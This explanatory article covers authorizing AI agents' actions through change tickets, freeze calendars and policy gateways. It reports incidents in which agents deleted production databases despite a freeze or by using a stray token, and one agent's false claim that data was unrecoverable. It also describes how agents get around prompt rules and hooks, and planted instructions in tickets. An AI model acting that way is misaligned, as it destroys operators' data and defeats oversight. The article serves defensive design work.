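# Authorizing an AI agent's actions by the state of change-management and policy systems

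## What it means to tie an agent's permission to another system's records

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as querying a database, editing a file or restarting a server. Organisations that let agents work on live systems have to decide when an agent may act. They can tie permission to a record outside the agent, such as a ticket in which a manager has approved a particular change, or a calendar of the hours when changes are allowed. When the agent proposes an action, software outside the model checks the record and blocks the action if the record does not support it. This combines two older practices. Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Change management is the procedure IT departments use to review and schedule changes to systems that people depend on.

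In a widely reported failure in July 2025, an AI agent's permissions were not tied to another system's records. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin told the agent in the chat that a code freeze was in force, meaning that it should change nothing, but it deleted the live database anyway. The instructions had included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and then posted that nobody could enforce one on such a service. The agent broke the new freeze seconds after that post, by Lemkin's account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

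Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable in a post that NDTV reproduced. Fortune reported that he also acknowledged the complaint about the freeze. Much of the rest of the account comes from Lemkin, and some of it from the agent. The figures of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies come from the agent's chat output, which Lemkin published. The same agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he rolled the database back successfully. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" on seeing empty query results is weak evidence of a cause, because the agent generated it after the event. It is also unclear where the eleven warnings in capital letters fit into the events. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges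 We Hit Vibe Coding* links them to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark from a video in which Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

These doubts don't change how the freeze worked. It was a set of sentences in a conversation. The model processed them with the rest of its input, and they could affect how likely it was to take a given action. No component that ran database commands had a freeze setting to check. SaaStr said that a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture, and that development and production had shared a single database, which Lemkin had not known.

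Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases. According to its current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database at all. For most apps, it can view production data through a read-only copy, and its structural changes in development reach production when the user publishes the app and approves them. This closes the route by which Lemkin lost the data. But the restriction is permanent, whereas a freeze is temporary and may forbid on Friday an edit that was acceptable on Thursday. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent discusses work without changing code, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze either.

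### Standing permissions and state checks

A tool call is a single action that the agent proposes, with a name and arguments. For example, the name might be "run this command", and the arguments might be the text of the command and the name of a database. The target is the system that the call would change. Authorization is the decision to permit or deny the call, while authentication establishes who is asking. Nobody has suggested that an impostor deleted Lemkin's data, so a better login would not have prevented the deletion.

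Two components carry out authorization. The enforcement point, which can stop a tool call, queries the decision point about whether the call may proceed. The decision point applies a policy to the call and the known facts, then returns allow or deny. Information about Lemkin's freeze did not reach either component.

The simplest policy is a standing permission, such as "this agent may write to the database orders-db". An administrator grants it once and it holds until somebody removes it. Access control lists work this way. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the owner of a resource sets these permissions before any specific request arrives, so somebody has to notify the owner when circumstances change. If nobody does, users accumulate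 privileges that they no longer need.

A state check is an authorization check whose answer depends on a record held by a system outside the agent. This record system might be a ticketing tool, a change calendar or an approval workflow. For example, a policy might let an agent write to orders-db only while change request CHG-1042 is approved and its window is open. The permission ends when the window closes, without anyone having to revoke it, or earlier if the approver withdraws the approval. The agent still needs an account on the database, so the state check narrows a standing permission rather than replacing it.

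Many of the controls that researchers have built for agents examine the agent's tool calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Progent, which evaluates conditions on tool calls; ToolFence, which traces where sensitive arguments came from and checks whether calls stay within a budget; and VIGIL, which checks the order of events across several calls. Controls like these can establish that a command would delete a table, or that an agent took an address from an untrusted document. They cannot establish from the call whether a manager has agreed to the deletion this Saturday, because that is a fact about the organisation.

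### How organisations manage change

Deliberate changes cause many outages, such as a faulty new version, a setting that worked in testing but fails under load, or two teams working on the same system at the same time. The usual defence is change management: anyone who wants to change a live system first files a change request, a record that describes the proposed change, and someone else reviews it.

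A typical change request has an identifier and states who wants the change, why they want it and which systems it affects. It also contains a risk estimate, the steps of the work, any test results and a plan for undoing the change if it goes wrong. Finally, it lists the scheduled start and end, the people who must approve it, and its status.

A request's status shows which stage it has reached. The request starts as a draft, which the requester can edit freely. After submission, reviewers assess the risk, check for conflicts with other work, and approve the request, reject it or send it back. An approved request is then scheduled. The implementer does the work at the scheduled time, and afterwards somebody records whether it succeeded and closes the request. Products name these stages differently, and the requester can usually cancel along the way. A person reading the ticket can easily understand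 the difference between "approved", "scheduled" and "in progress", but a decision point needs an exact list of the statuses that count as permission. If its policy only checks for an approver's name on the ticket, it will accept a request that was closed last month.

How much approval a change needs depends on its type. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three:

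| Type | When it applies | Who approves | What a state check can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, low-risk work that follows a documented procedure, such as renewing a certificate | The organisation approves the procedure once, in advance | A match between the action and the approved procedure |
| Normal | Most other planned work | A manager or a change advisory board assesses each request | An approved request that covers the action, and an open window |
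| Emergency | Work that cannot wait, such as closing a hole that attackers are using | A small group decides quickly, and some of the paperwork follows later | A fast approval or a separate emergency route |

Standard changes seem well suited to an agent because nobody has to sign off on each one or wait for approval. They are also the changes in which human judgement is most removed from the action. Somebody approved the procedure, perhaps a year ago, expecting a careful engineer to follow it, and the check can only establish that the agent's call resembles that procedure.

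Maintenance windows and change freezes govern when changes can be made. A maintenance window is a period in which specified changes may go ahead, often at night or at a weekend, when few customers would notice an interruption. A change freeze is a period in which the organisation forbids changes, apart from stated exceptions. Retailers commonly declare one before the Christmas season, and finance departments at the close of the year. A freeze normally overrides any window that falls inside it. A state check must confirm that there is an approved request and no applicable freeze. The absence of a freeze is harder to verify, because an empty reply from the calendar may mean that there is no freeze or that the query went to the wrong calendar.

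### Attributes, conditions and the division of roles

Computer security allowed for such conditions long before language models were connected to databases. Hu and colleagues define attribute-based access control as a method that grants or denies a request based on attributes of the subject making it, attributes of the object, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: cardiology". Environment conditions are changeable facts that belong to neither subject nor object, such as the time, the location and the current threat level. When a value changes, the next decision can change even if the rules stay the same. Their guide allows the subject to be a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, but requires it to act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform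 the operation.

A company-wide freeze fits this scheme exactly because it is an environment condition, like the time of day. A change request fits less well because its approval depends on the object: CHG-1042 names one database and one operation. If a policy only checked whether some approved request existed, the agent could use one team's approval on another team's database. The decision point has to compare the record's fields with the call's arguments, which is much harder than checking the time.

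The guide also distinguishes natural-language policy, which is written for people and may be ambiguous, from digital policy, which consists of rules a machine can enforce. Somebody has to translate the first into the second. Lemkin's freeze was natural-language policy that nobody had translated. The omission would have been obvious with a conventional program, because the program could not have read the instruction. An agent can read it and will usually reply that it understands, which makes the translation look unnecessary.

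The division of labour among the components is older still. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017), a standard language for writing access policies, assigns four roles. The policy enforcement point requests decisions and enforces them, the policy decision point evaluates the policy, the policy information point supplies attribute values, and the policy administration point creates the policy. OASIS relates the decision and enforcement points to the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" in a 1996 international standard. An XACML evaluation can return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if no policy covers the request, or "Indeterminate" if the evaluation fails, as it might when a ticketing tool does not respond.

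In a state check, the record system acts as the information point, which shifts some power to the people who can change its records. Security staff usually control the policy, but anyone with an account on the ticketing tool may be able to edit a ticket. If the policy is "allow whatever an approved ticket covers", the people who can edit and approve tickets are in effect granting access to production, whether or not they see their work that way.

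Designs for agents have kept the old division between making a decision and enforcing it. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system whose client takes about ten lines of code to add to an existing agent. The client watches each tool call, sends the context to a server and enforces the server's decision. The server decides by rules, with the help of a language model, or by referring the call to a person. In XACML's terms, the client is an enforcement point and the server is a decision point.

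### What differs when an agent does the work

Conventional automation already uses state checks. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* shows one in a runbook, which is a script of operational steps. An early step queries a change calendar, and the runbook continues to the next step, launching a server, only if the calendar's state is "OPEN". The check is part of the script it governs. This is tolerable because an engineer wrote the steps in a fixed order, others can read them beforehand, and the runbook will not skip the check to reach a later step.

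An agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this undermines advance approval for a whole tool or account, because nobody knows at the time of consent which calls will follow. Permitted steps can also combine to cause harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. Both points favour checking each call as the agent makes it. They also mean that a calendar lookup gives little assurance if it is just another tool the agent is supposed to use first, because the agent could skip it and go ahead with the deletion.

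An engineer about to type a destructive command has often heard about the change freeze in a meeting, sits near colleagues and may hesitate. Change management never had to write this safeguard down, and an agent acts too fast for it to work. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with its recent backups, through a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, relays founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that security rules in prompts do not work as enforceable controls.

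The PocketOS case supports that conclusion, but the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose and in practice carried broad rights over PocketOS's infrastructure. A state check in front of the agent's usual tools would have stopped the deletion only if the call to Railway had also passed through it. Lemkin's case adds another complication, because where development and production share one database, a policy that protects "production" works only if the decision point has data showing that the development database is also the live one.

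Agents also read text that other people wrote, and may act on it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites AgentDojo, a test environment in which the data that tools return to an agent may contain hostile instructions. Tickets can contain such instructions too. Suppose someone comments on a change request, "Approver is happy for this to start early." An engineer would probably telephone the approver, but a model might take the comment as permission. A decision point that reads only the status field and the scheduled times would ignore the comment, which is a strong reason to keep the decision outside the model. However, a person who can alter the status or the times can still cause a wrong decision.

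### The example: CHG-1042

An invented case brings these parts together. A company keeps its customers' orders in a production database called orders-db. The team responsible for orders wants to store a promised delivery date with each order, and this requires a schema migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database. An agent is to apply it. The change request reads as follows:

| Field | Value |
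|---|---|
| Identifier | CHG-1042 |
| Type | Normal |
| Requester | An engineer on the orders team |
| Implementer | The agent, under its own account |
| Target | orders-db, production |
| Operation | Apply migration 0187, which adds the column "promised_date" to the table "orders" |
| Risk | Low: the column is new and may stay empty |
| Plan for undoing it | Remove the column |
| Approver | The lead of the database team, who did not write the migration |
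| Window | Saturday, 22:00 to 24:00 UTC |
| Status | Approved |

The agent's tool call has the name "apply_migration" and three arguments: the target orders-db, the migration 0187 and the change request CHG-1042. The enforcement point holds the call and passes it to the decision point. The decision point fetches the record from the ticketing tool, fetches any freezes from the change calendar, and evaluates one expression:

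```
allow  =  the agent's account may write to the target
     and  the record's status is "approved"
     and  the record's implementer is this agent
     and  the record's target equals the call's target
     and  the record's operation equals the call's operation
     and  window start <= current time < window end
     and  no freeze covers the target at the current time
```

The first line is the standing permission. The others depend on facts outside the agent, and a single false line is enough for a denial. With both kinds of policy side by side, the difference shows in calls that the same agent might make in the same week:

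| Tool call | Standing permission alone | With the state check |
|---|---|---|
| Migration 0187 on orders-db, Friday 15:00 | Allow | Deny: the window has not opened |
| Migration 0187 on orders-db, Saturday 22:10 | Allow | Allow |
| Delete the table "orders" in orders-db, Saturday 22:10 | Allow | Deny: the record covers a different operation |
| Migration 0187 on orders-db, Saturday 22:10, after the approver has withdrawn approval | Allow | Deny: the status is no longer "approved" |
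| Migration 0187 on orders-db, Sunday 09:00 | Allow | Deny: the window has closed |

The deletion on Saturday evening most resembles Lemkin's loss. An approved request exists and its window is open, so a check of only status and time would let the deletion through. The expression blocks it because it also compares operations. It does not test the migration, however. If 0187 contained a mistake that the database team lead had overlooked, the decision point would still return allow at 22:10, and the mistake would reach orders-db under a valid approval.

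## Where the check sits and how it is made unavoidable

The expression for CHG-1042 can deny only the calls that reach it. If the agent has another way to change orders-db, it can still do so after the window has closed or the approver has changed their mind. A company can place the check at four points between the model and the database, and each leaves different ways around the check.

### An instruction in the prompt

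The easiest check to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions: "Before you change orders-db, confirm that an approved change request covers the change and that its window is open." Like Lemkin's freeze, this is only text in the model's input. The model learns the request's status only if it looks the request up, and it may misread the result. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can also undermine the instruction. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that language models do not robustly separate commands from data, and recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor.

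An instruction does not block any route to the database, and a model may disobey it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a violation rate of 26.67% in an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, where only written safety rules restrained the model. The figure is a rough guide, because Microsoft was introducing a product to replace such rules, and other models or attacks would produce different figures. But even a much lower rate would be too high for a production database, because an agent may make thousands of calls.

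### A hook in the agent's runtime

A model only produces output. The program around it, the runtime, finds the tool calls in that output and executes them. A hook is code that the runtime runs just before a tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments and can read the session history. It can block the call whatever the model outputs.

In *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw*, Windley (2026) modified the agent framework OpenClaw to add a hook of this kind. The hook is an enforcement point that intercepts each call immediately before the tool runs and sends it to a separate decision point. The decision point applies rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS in which each rule permits or forbids an action. If the decision point denies a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and continues working. Windley offers the policies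 as illustrations, not for production use.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, its policy plugin compares the framework's settings with written requirements and reports differences, but does not enforce policy on tool calls at request time. An operator could easily assume that it does. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a handler that does enforce policy on tool calls and denies any call that no rule permits. The handler gives every request the same resource, so a rule about orders-db would have to use other fields of the request.

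Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as a layer between the agent's client and the servers that provide tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. But in the examples Microsoft (2026) published in May, the checks run in the same process as the agent. Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* shows the developer's code calling an evaluator, which applies the rules locally or queries a remote policy server. The remote server protects the rules from the agent, but it does not protect the code that is supposed to call the server.

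Anyone who can edit the agent's code or configuration can therefore change or remove a hook. That may include the agent, if it can write to the files that define its own runtime. People can also disable a hook by accident. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit denies calls when an evaluation fails, but allows every call if no policies are loaded. A developer who forgets the policy files may still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, which denies whatever the rules do not allow.

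A loaded policy can be nearly as permissive. One Rego sample in Microsoft's tutorial has a rule, under the comment "Block file deletion unconditionally", that allows any tool not named "file_delete". In Rego, a call passes if any "allow" rule matches, so this rule admits every other tool, and a different rule in the sample still lets administrators delete files.

Even a correct hook covers only its own runtime. It does not intercept a second agent running elsewhere, or a script that the agent writes and a scheduler runs later. Shell access is also a problem, because the hook on a tool like "run_command" receives the text of the command and has to determine what the command would do.

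### A gateway between the agent and the target

A gateway, or proxy, is a separate service that receives the agent's requests and forwards the permitted ones to the target. It reads the request and the caller's authenticated identity, but usually not the conversation that led to the request. A platform or security team runs it, so the agent's developers cannot loosen the rules by editing the agent.

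AWS sells a gateway of this type as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach Cedar policies to the gateway without changing their agents' code. Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would always deny.

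AWS illustrates the rules with a shop's discount policy that takes the customer's tier from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, and the order quantity from the model's own tool call. The same division applies to orders-db. The agent may supply the identifier CHG-1042 as an argument, because the decision point can look it up, but it must not supply the status "approved".

AgentCore's policies can also refer to earlier events. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of requiring an approval before a transfer in the same session. That rule would not cover CHG-1042, whose approver acted in a ticketing tool, possibly days before the agent's session began. The gateway would need code to query that tool. That code could go in an interceptor, a custom function that runs before or after each tool call, as described in HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda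 interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a republished AWS article.

AWS describes the enforcement as covering all tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so it does not cover traffic that takes another path. An agent that has the database password and a network connection to orders-db can log in directly, and the gateway will have no record of the session.

### A check inside the target

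A check in the target system can cover every command the target carries out, whichever client sent it. For example, some databases can run a function before any change to a table's structure, and that function could refuse any change that arrives without a valid approval. An agent cannot avoid this check by taking another network path. However, anyone with administrator rights to the database, including an agent, can still alter the function or switch it off.

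A target usually has less information about the purpose of a command. The database receives an account name and a statement, so some other component has to pass along the identifier CHG-1042 and fetch the record. Many targets, particularly cloud services and purchased software, also don't let customers add such a check.

The remaining ways around the check go through the infrastructure that the target runs on. For example, a person can delete the disk that holds a database's data without sending the database a command. The agent in the PocketOS incident bypassed the database this way.

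### Complete mediation and the PocketOS deletion

These placements all fall short, to different degrees, of complete mediation, one of the design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Bartoli's *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their wording, which begins "Every access to every object must be checked". For a state check, this means that every route for changing the target has to pass through an enforcement point, because an agent looking for a way to finish its task needs only one unchecked route to get around the check.

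PocketOS had such a route because of an access token, which its agent used to delete the storage volume on 24 April 2026. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, working in the coding tool Cursor, found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent the delete command directly to the public interface of Railway, the cloud provider, which accepted the token.

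None of the usual places for a check lay on this path, or none would have helped much:

- **Prompt.** Crane writes that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules contained safeguards. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, so read literally the rule did not mention cloud storage.
- **Hook.** A hook would have received a command line that identified the volume only by a string of characters. Nothing in the published command marks the volume as production.
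- **Gateway.** The call bypassed any gateway in front of the agent's normal tools.
- **Database.** A check inside the database would not have run, because Railway removed the storage beneath it.

Railway's interface was the one component that the request had to pass through. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the interface had always run an operation once an authenticated client called it. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface for programs did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay there on 1 May. The delay limits the damage from an unapproved deletion, whichever route the request takes, but it does not establish whether anyone approved the deletion. Leib (2026), citing Crane, reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*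 that PocketOS got its data back.

Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. A token confined to staging should have stopped a deletion in production. However, Abdelwahab does not list a token for domain changes alone. The nearest option is the set of permissions that users can grant to third-party applications.

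Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, and writes that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That holds only if the agent has no other credential. Even with the MCP server available, the PocketOS agent could still have found the token in the file.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

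The practical solution is for the gateway, not the agent, to have the credential for the target. The agent can keep its account on orders-db, which the first line of the policy for CHG-1042 requires, but the gateway holds the password and logs in for the agent after the check. The agent's only credential identifies it to the gateway. If the agent copies that credential into a script or passes it to another agent, the resulting calls still go through the state check.

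Products support this to different degrees. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, another republished AWS article, describes using the gateway with a separate AWS service that manages credentials. Microsoft's toolkit does not track which keys an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. Microsoft suggests adding short-lived credentials from an external secret manager.

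Network rules provide a second barrier if a credential leaks. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Deploy a Self-Evolving AI Assistant* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in an isolated container. The container blocks connections to unlisted network addresses and refers them to an operator for approval. This would work well to keep an agent from connecting directly to orders-db. It would have helped less at PocketOS if the agent's staging work also needed Railway, because the address in the published command handles all of Railway's operations, from harmless ones to volume deletions.

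### The model built for human operators

Google reorganised access to its production systems along these lines to guard against mistakes and abuse by its own administrators. The project, Zero Touch Prod, requires every production change to be made by automation, validated by software beforehand, or made through an audited emergency route. Google, which described the project in a 2020 book chapter, estimates that it could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated.

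Safe proxies do much of the checking. Each proxy sits between the engineer's client and the target. A configuration makes the target accept calls only from the proxy and lists the operations that each client role may invoke. The proxy logs all requests and commands.

One safe proxy, the Tool Proxy, handles command-line tools. To stop a job on Borg, Google's cluster management system, for example, an engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for a member of another group, the administrators' leads, to approve it. The proxy then runs the command and returns the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies.

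Replacing the wait for a lead with a lookup of CHG-1042 would turn this into a state check, but it would remove a safeguard, because the lead can read the command before approving it. Google's sample policy depends on this safeguard, since it lets administrators run the Borg tool with any parameters. Someone who approved a change request on Wednesday has not read the command that arrives on Saturday, so the software has to compare the command with the request.

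Unlike a gateway that stores passwords, Google's proxy forwards the caller's identity and runs nothing under a role of its own, so the proxy itself confers no high privileges. Google still lists it as a central machine that an attacker could take over. A gateway that holds the password for orders-db is a more valuable target, and the company has to protect it at least as well as the database.

By 2024 Google had extended the controls, and most staff had no shell access to production machines (Google, 2024). For teams that cannot predict which commands they will need, a program on the machine accepts commands only from a trusted proxy run by a security team. Google keeps one route that needs no second person, for staff who would otherwise be locked out of their own systems. It stores the keys for this route offline in tamper-resistant hardware.

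Google names administrative access and the software supply chain as two main ways into a production service. It protects the supply chain by requiring that production programs and job configurations come from peer-reviewed code. This matters for any agent that writes code, because an agent with no access to orders-db may still be able to add a migration to the application's source code, which the deployment pipeline will later apply with its own credentials.

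### KedgeFlow: a design for agents

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, published in October, apply the same separation to agents. Their design assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent proposes, for example through instructions hidden in a ticket. It divides the system into an untrusted agent, a control plane that admits requests, and a gateway that holds the credentials. A change would pass through it as follows:

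1. The agent proposes an action, and an adapter records the action, target and parameters in a fixed form.
2. The control plane compares the proposal with its policy and with statements from independent sources. For CHG-1042, the ticketing tool could be such a source. A claim of approval from the agent does not count.
3. If the proposal passes, the control plane signs a grant for that exact action, target and set of parameters.
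4. The agent presents the grant to the gateway, which authenticates the agent, compares the request with the grant and uses up a permission that works only once.
5. The gateway obtains a credential that is valid only for the target, confirms that the policy is still current, and sends the command.

The agent handles the grant but never the target's credential. According to He and Yu, the design depends on complete mediation. They say a company must find and restrict direct interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, subagents, administrative clients and inherited tokens, and that a hook on the agent's side does not close these routes.

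The implementation passed all 58 of its tests, including twelve adversarial scenarios. In one, a planted runbook contained an instruction to take a protected server out of service. In another, a tool's output contained a forged approval. The control plane issued no grant in either case. When the agent obtained a valid grant and then substituted a different target, the gateway rejected the request. Three attempts to reach the target directly also failed. But under a deliberately permissive policy, the control plane issued a valid grant for an undesirable action, and the action went ahead.

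No language model took part in these tests. A script played the compromised agent, a mock served as the target, and a minimal stand-in made the admission decisions, all on one workstation. He and Yu did not test real databases or cloud services, recovery from crashes, or whether independent implementations would work together. The largest gap is in mediation, because the three direct attempts covered only routes that the experimenters had chosen. He and Yu did not test whether the operating system would keep the gateway's credentials from the agent. They also did not search a production environment for every client that could change the target, and a company has to do that search for its own systems.

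### An inventory of routes to orders-db

The search should start from the database, because a list of the agent's tools would have missed the token at PocketOS. The team responsible for orders-db could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the effects to control. For orders-db these include changing a table's structure, changing or deleting rows, deleting the database or its storage, and restoring an old copy over the current one. Switching off a check belongs on the list as well.
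2. For each effect, list every interface that can produce it, including those of the cloud provider and the backup system.
3. For each interface, list the credentials that it accepts and find the copies. Search source code, configuration files, developers' machines and the deployment system. Record what each credential can do, whatever its name or original purpose.
4. Mark the routes that the agent could use, directly or through a subagent, a shell, or code that it can get deployed.
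5. Close each marked route or send it through the gateway. If one has to stay open for emergencies, name its owner and log its use.
6. Test each closure from the agent's own environment, with a harmless operation on a test copy that has the same access rules.

The first pass might produce a list like this:

| Route to orders-db | How the agent might use it | Closure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database login | It finds the password in a configuration file | Change the password, store the new one only in the gateway, and accept connections only from the gateway | Log in from the agent's machine and expect a refusal |
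| Cloud provider's interface | It finds a token with rights over storage | Revoke the token, issue narrower ones, and delay deletions | Try to delete a test volume with each token that remains |
| Shell on the database server | It inherits a developer's remote session | Remove the agent's access and its copies of the keys | Open a session from the agent's machine and expect a refusal |
| Deployment pipeline | It adds a migration to the application's code | Require a second person's review, and run the state check before the pipeline applies a migration | Submit a test migration without a change request |
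| Backup system | It restores last week's copy over the live data | Send restore requests through the gateway | Request a restore on the test copy |
| Subagent or scheduled script | It hands the task to a process outside its own runtime | Give these processes no credentials for the target | Start one and try to log in |

The list of routes will go out of date as people create tokens and connect new tools. The team can catch some of the missing routes by comparing the database's log with the gateway's. If the database records a structural change and the gateway has no matching request, the change came through a route that is not on the list. This comparison would not reveal a deletion of the underlying storage, so the team also needs to compare the cloud provider's log with the gateway's.

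## How the decision learns the state of tickets, calendars and policies

Even when every route to orders-db goes through the gateway, the decision point still needs to check whether CHG-1042 is approved and whether its window is open. The policy is a rule that the company may revise once or twice a year. It doesn't contain these facts, which change all day as people approve and withdraw requests and as windows open and close.

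One rule can cover every change request because the facts come from outside the rule. A company could instead write each freeze into the policy as a rule that forbids changes. According to the AWS article that HKU SPACE republished, such a rule takes effect immediately in AgentCore, so it works well as an emergency stop. It works less well for ordinary freezes, because somebody has to edit the production access policy before every holiday and remember to undo the edit afterwards.

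### The facts a check may need

A state check on orders-db could draw on several record systems besides the ticketing tool:

| Fact | Usual record system | What supports the action | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change status | Ticketing tool | The status "approved" | The approver agreed by telephone to cancel, and nobody updated the ticket |
| Calendar state | Change calendar | An open window and no freeze | Nobody entered the freeze |
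| Test or policy-scan result | Build system | A pass for this version of the migration | The pass belongs to an earlier version |
| Open incident | Incident tracker | No open incident affecting the database | Staff filed the incident under the application's name |
| Service health | Monitoring system | Load and error rate within limits | Monitoring has stopped, and the last reading was healthy |
| Customer consent | Contract or customer records | Consent to this operation on this date | The customer agreed to something else |

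A policy scan is an automated comparison of a proposed change with company rules, such as a ban on dropping columns. The authorization policy checks for a record of a scan result, a change status or a customer's consent, but it has to establish that there is no incident or freeze.

### Four ways to supply a fact

Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes several ways to get such facts to a decision point. The methods differ mainly in which system reads the record and when. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source decision point whose users write policies in the language Rego.

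**Query during evaluation.** The decision point queries the ticketing tool while the agent's call waits. OPA has a built-in function for this. OPA's documentation calls the resulting data "perfectly fresh", although the approver could still withdraw approval a second later. Every decision depends on the network and the ticketing tool. The function does not retry failed requests, so the enforcement point must handle cases where OPA returns no decision. OPA also needs a credential for the ticketing tool, which is another secret to protect. Because OPA can fetch data only over HTTP, AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* recommends adding a small service that queries the source and converts the reply into a form OPA can read.

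**Copying in advance** means that another program loads the records into the decision point's memory before any call arrives. Open Policy Agent (OPA) can periodically download a bundle of policies and data, or a replicator can push individual changes to it. In OPA's example, a server copies the source every five minutes and OPA downloads from that server every two, so the combined delays can leave the data seven minutes out of date. If the approver withdrew CHG-1042 at 22:05, the decision point might keep allowing the migration until 22:12. Pushing each change as it happens shortens the delay. All the data has to fit in memory, but the server can leave out closed requests.

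**A trusted intermediary can attach the record to the request.** The gateway fetches the record before asking for a decision. The record is as current as the gateway's lookup, or its cache if it keeps one. This makes the gateway's code depend on the policy. If the database team adds a rule about test results, somebody also has to update the gateway to fetch them.

The ticketing tool issues a **signed statement**, with an expiry time, that CHG-1042 is approved for a certain window. The decision point verifies the signature and the expiry without contacting the tool. Even the agent can carry the statement, because any alteration would invalidate the signature. AgentCore uses this method for identity. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a token, signed by AWS and valid for 15 minutes, that carries the session's identifier and the original caller from one component to the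 next. But a signed approval stays valid until it expires, even if the approver has changed their mind. The decision point could check the ticketing tool for a revocation, but that would bring back the network request that the signature avoided.

| Method | Freshness | Speed | Load on the record system | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query during evaluation | Current when queried | Waits for the record system | One query per decision | The record system and the connection to it |
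| Copy in advance | As old as the copying delays combined | Fast, from memory | Steady, however many calls agents make | The copying program as well |
| Trusted intermediary | As fresh as its lookup or cache | Waits for the lookup unless it has a cached copy | Up to one query per call | The intermediary's code as well |
| Signed statement | Fixed at signing | Fast, one signature check | One request per statement | The signing key and the clock that checks expiry |

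A single policy can combine these methods. For orders-db, the status of CHG-1042 is worth querying afresh, because a person may withdraw approval at any time. A test result for migration 0187 is well suited to a signed statement. If the statement identifies the exact version of the migration, the result of that test run will not change.

### Why the agent's word does not count

In all four methods, the fact originates in the record system. Letting the agent look up CHG-1042 and include "status: approved" in its tool call would take less work, but the decision point would then be checking the model's output against itself.

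*LEANGUARD* (2026), a design for guardrails around agents' tool calls, treats the whole call as untrusted data. The host software intercepts the call, takes a snapshot of the system that holds the real records, and derives the facts for the policy from that snapshot. In one example, an attacker writes a note saying that the customer has already approved. Even if the note misleads the model, it cannot satisfy the policy, because the policy's facts come from the snapshot.

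The source must also suit the fact. CommitGate, the design in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), accepts each type of claim only from an issuer trusted for that type. Under this rule, a signed message from the monitoring system could establish that orders-db is healthy but not that a manager approved the migration.

### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

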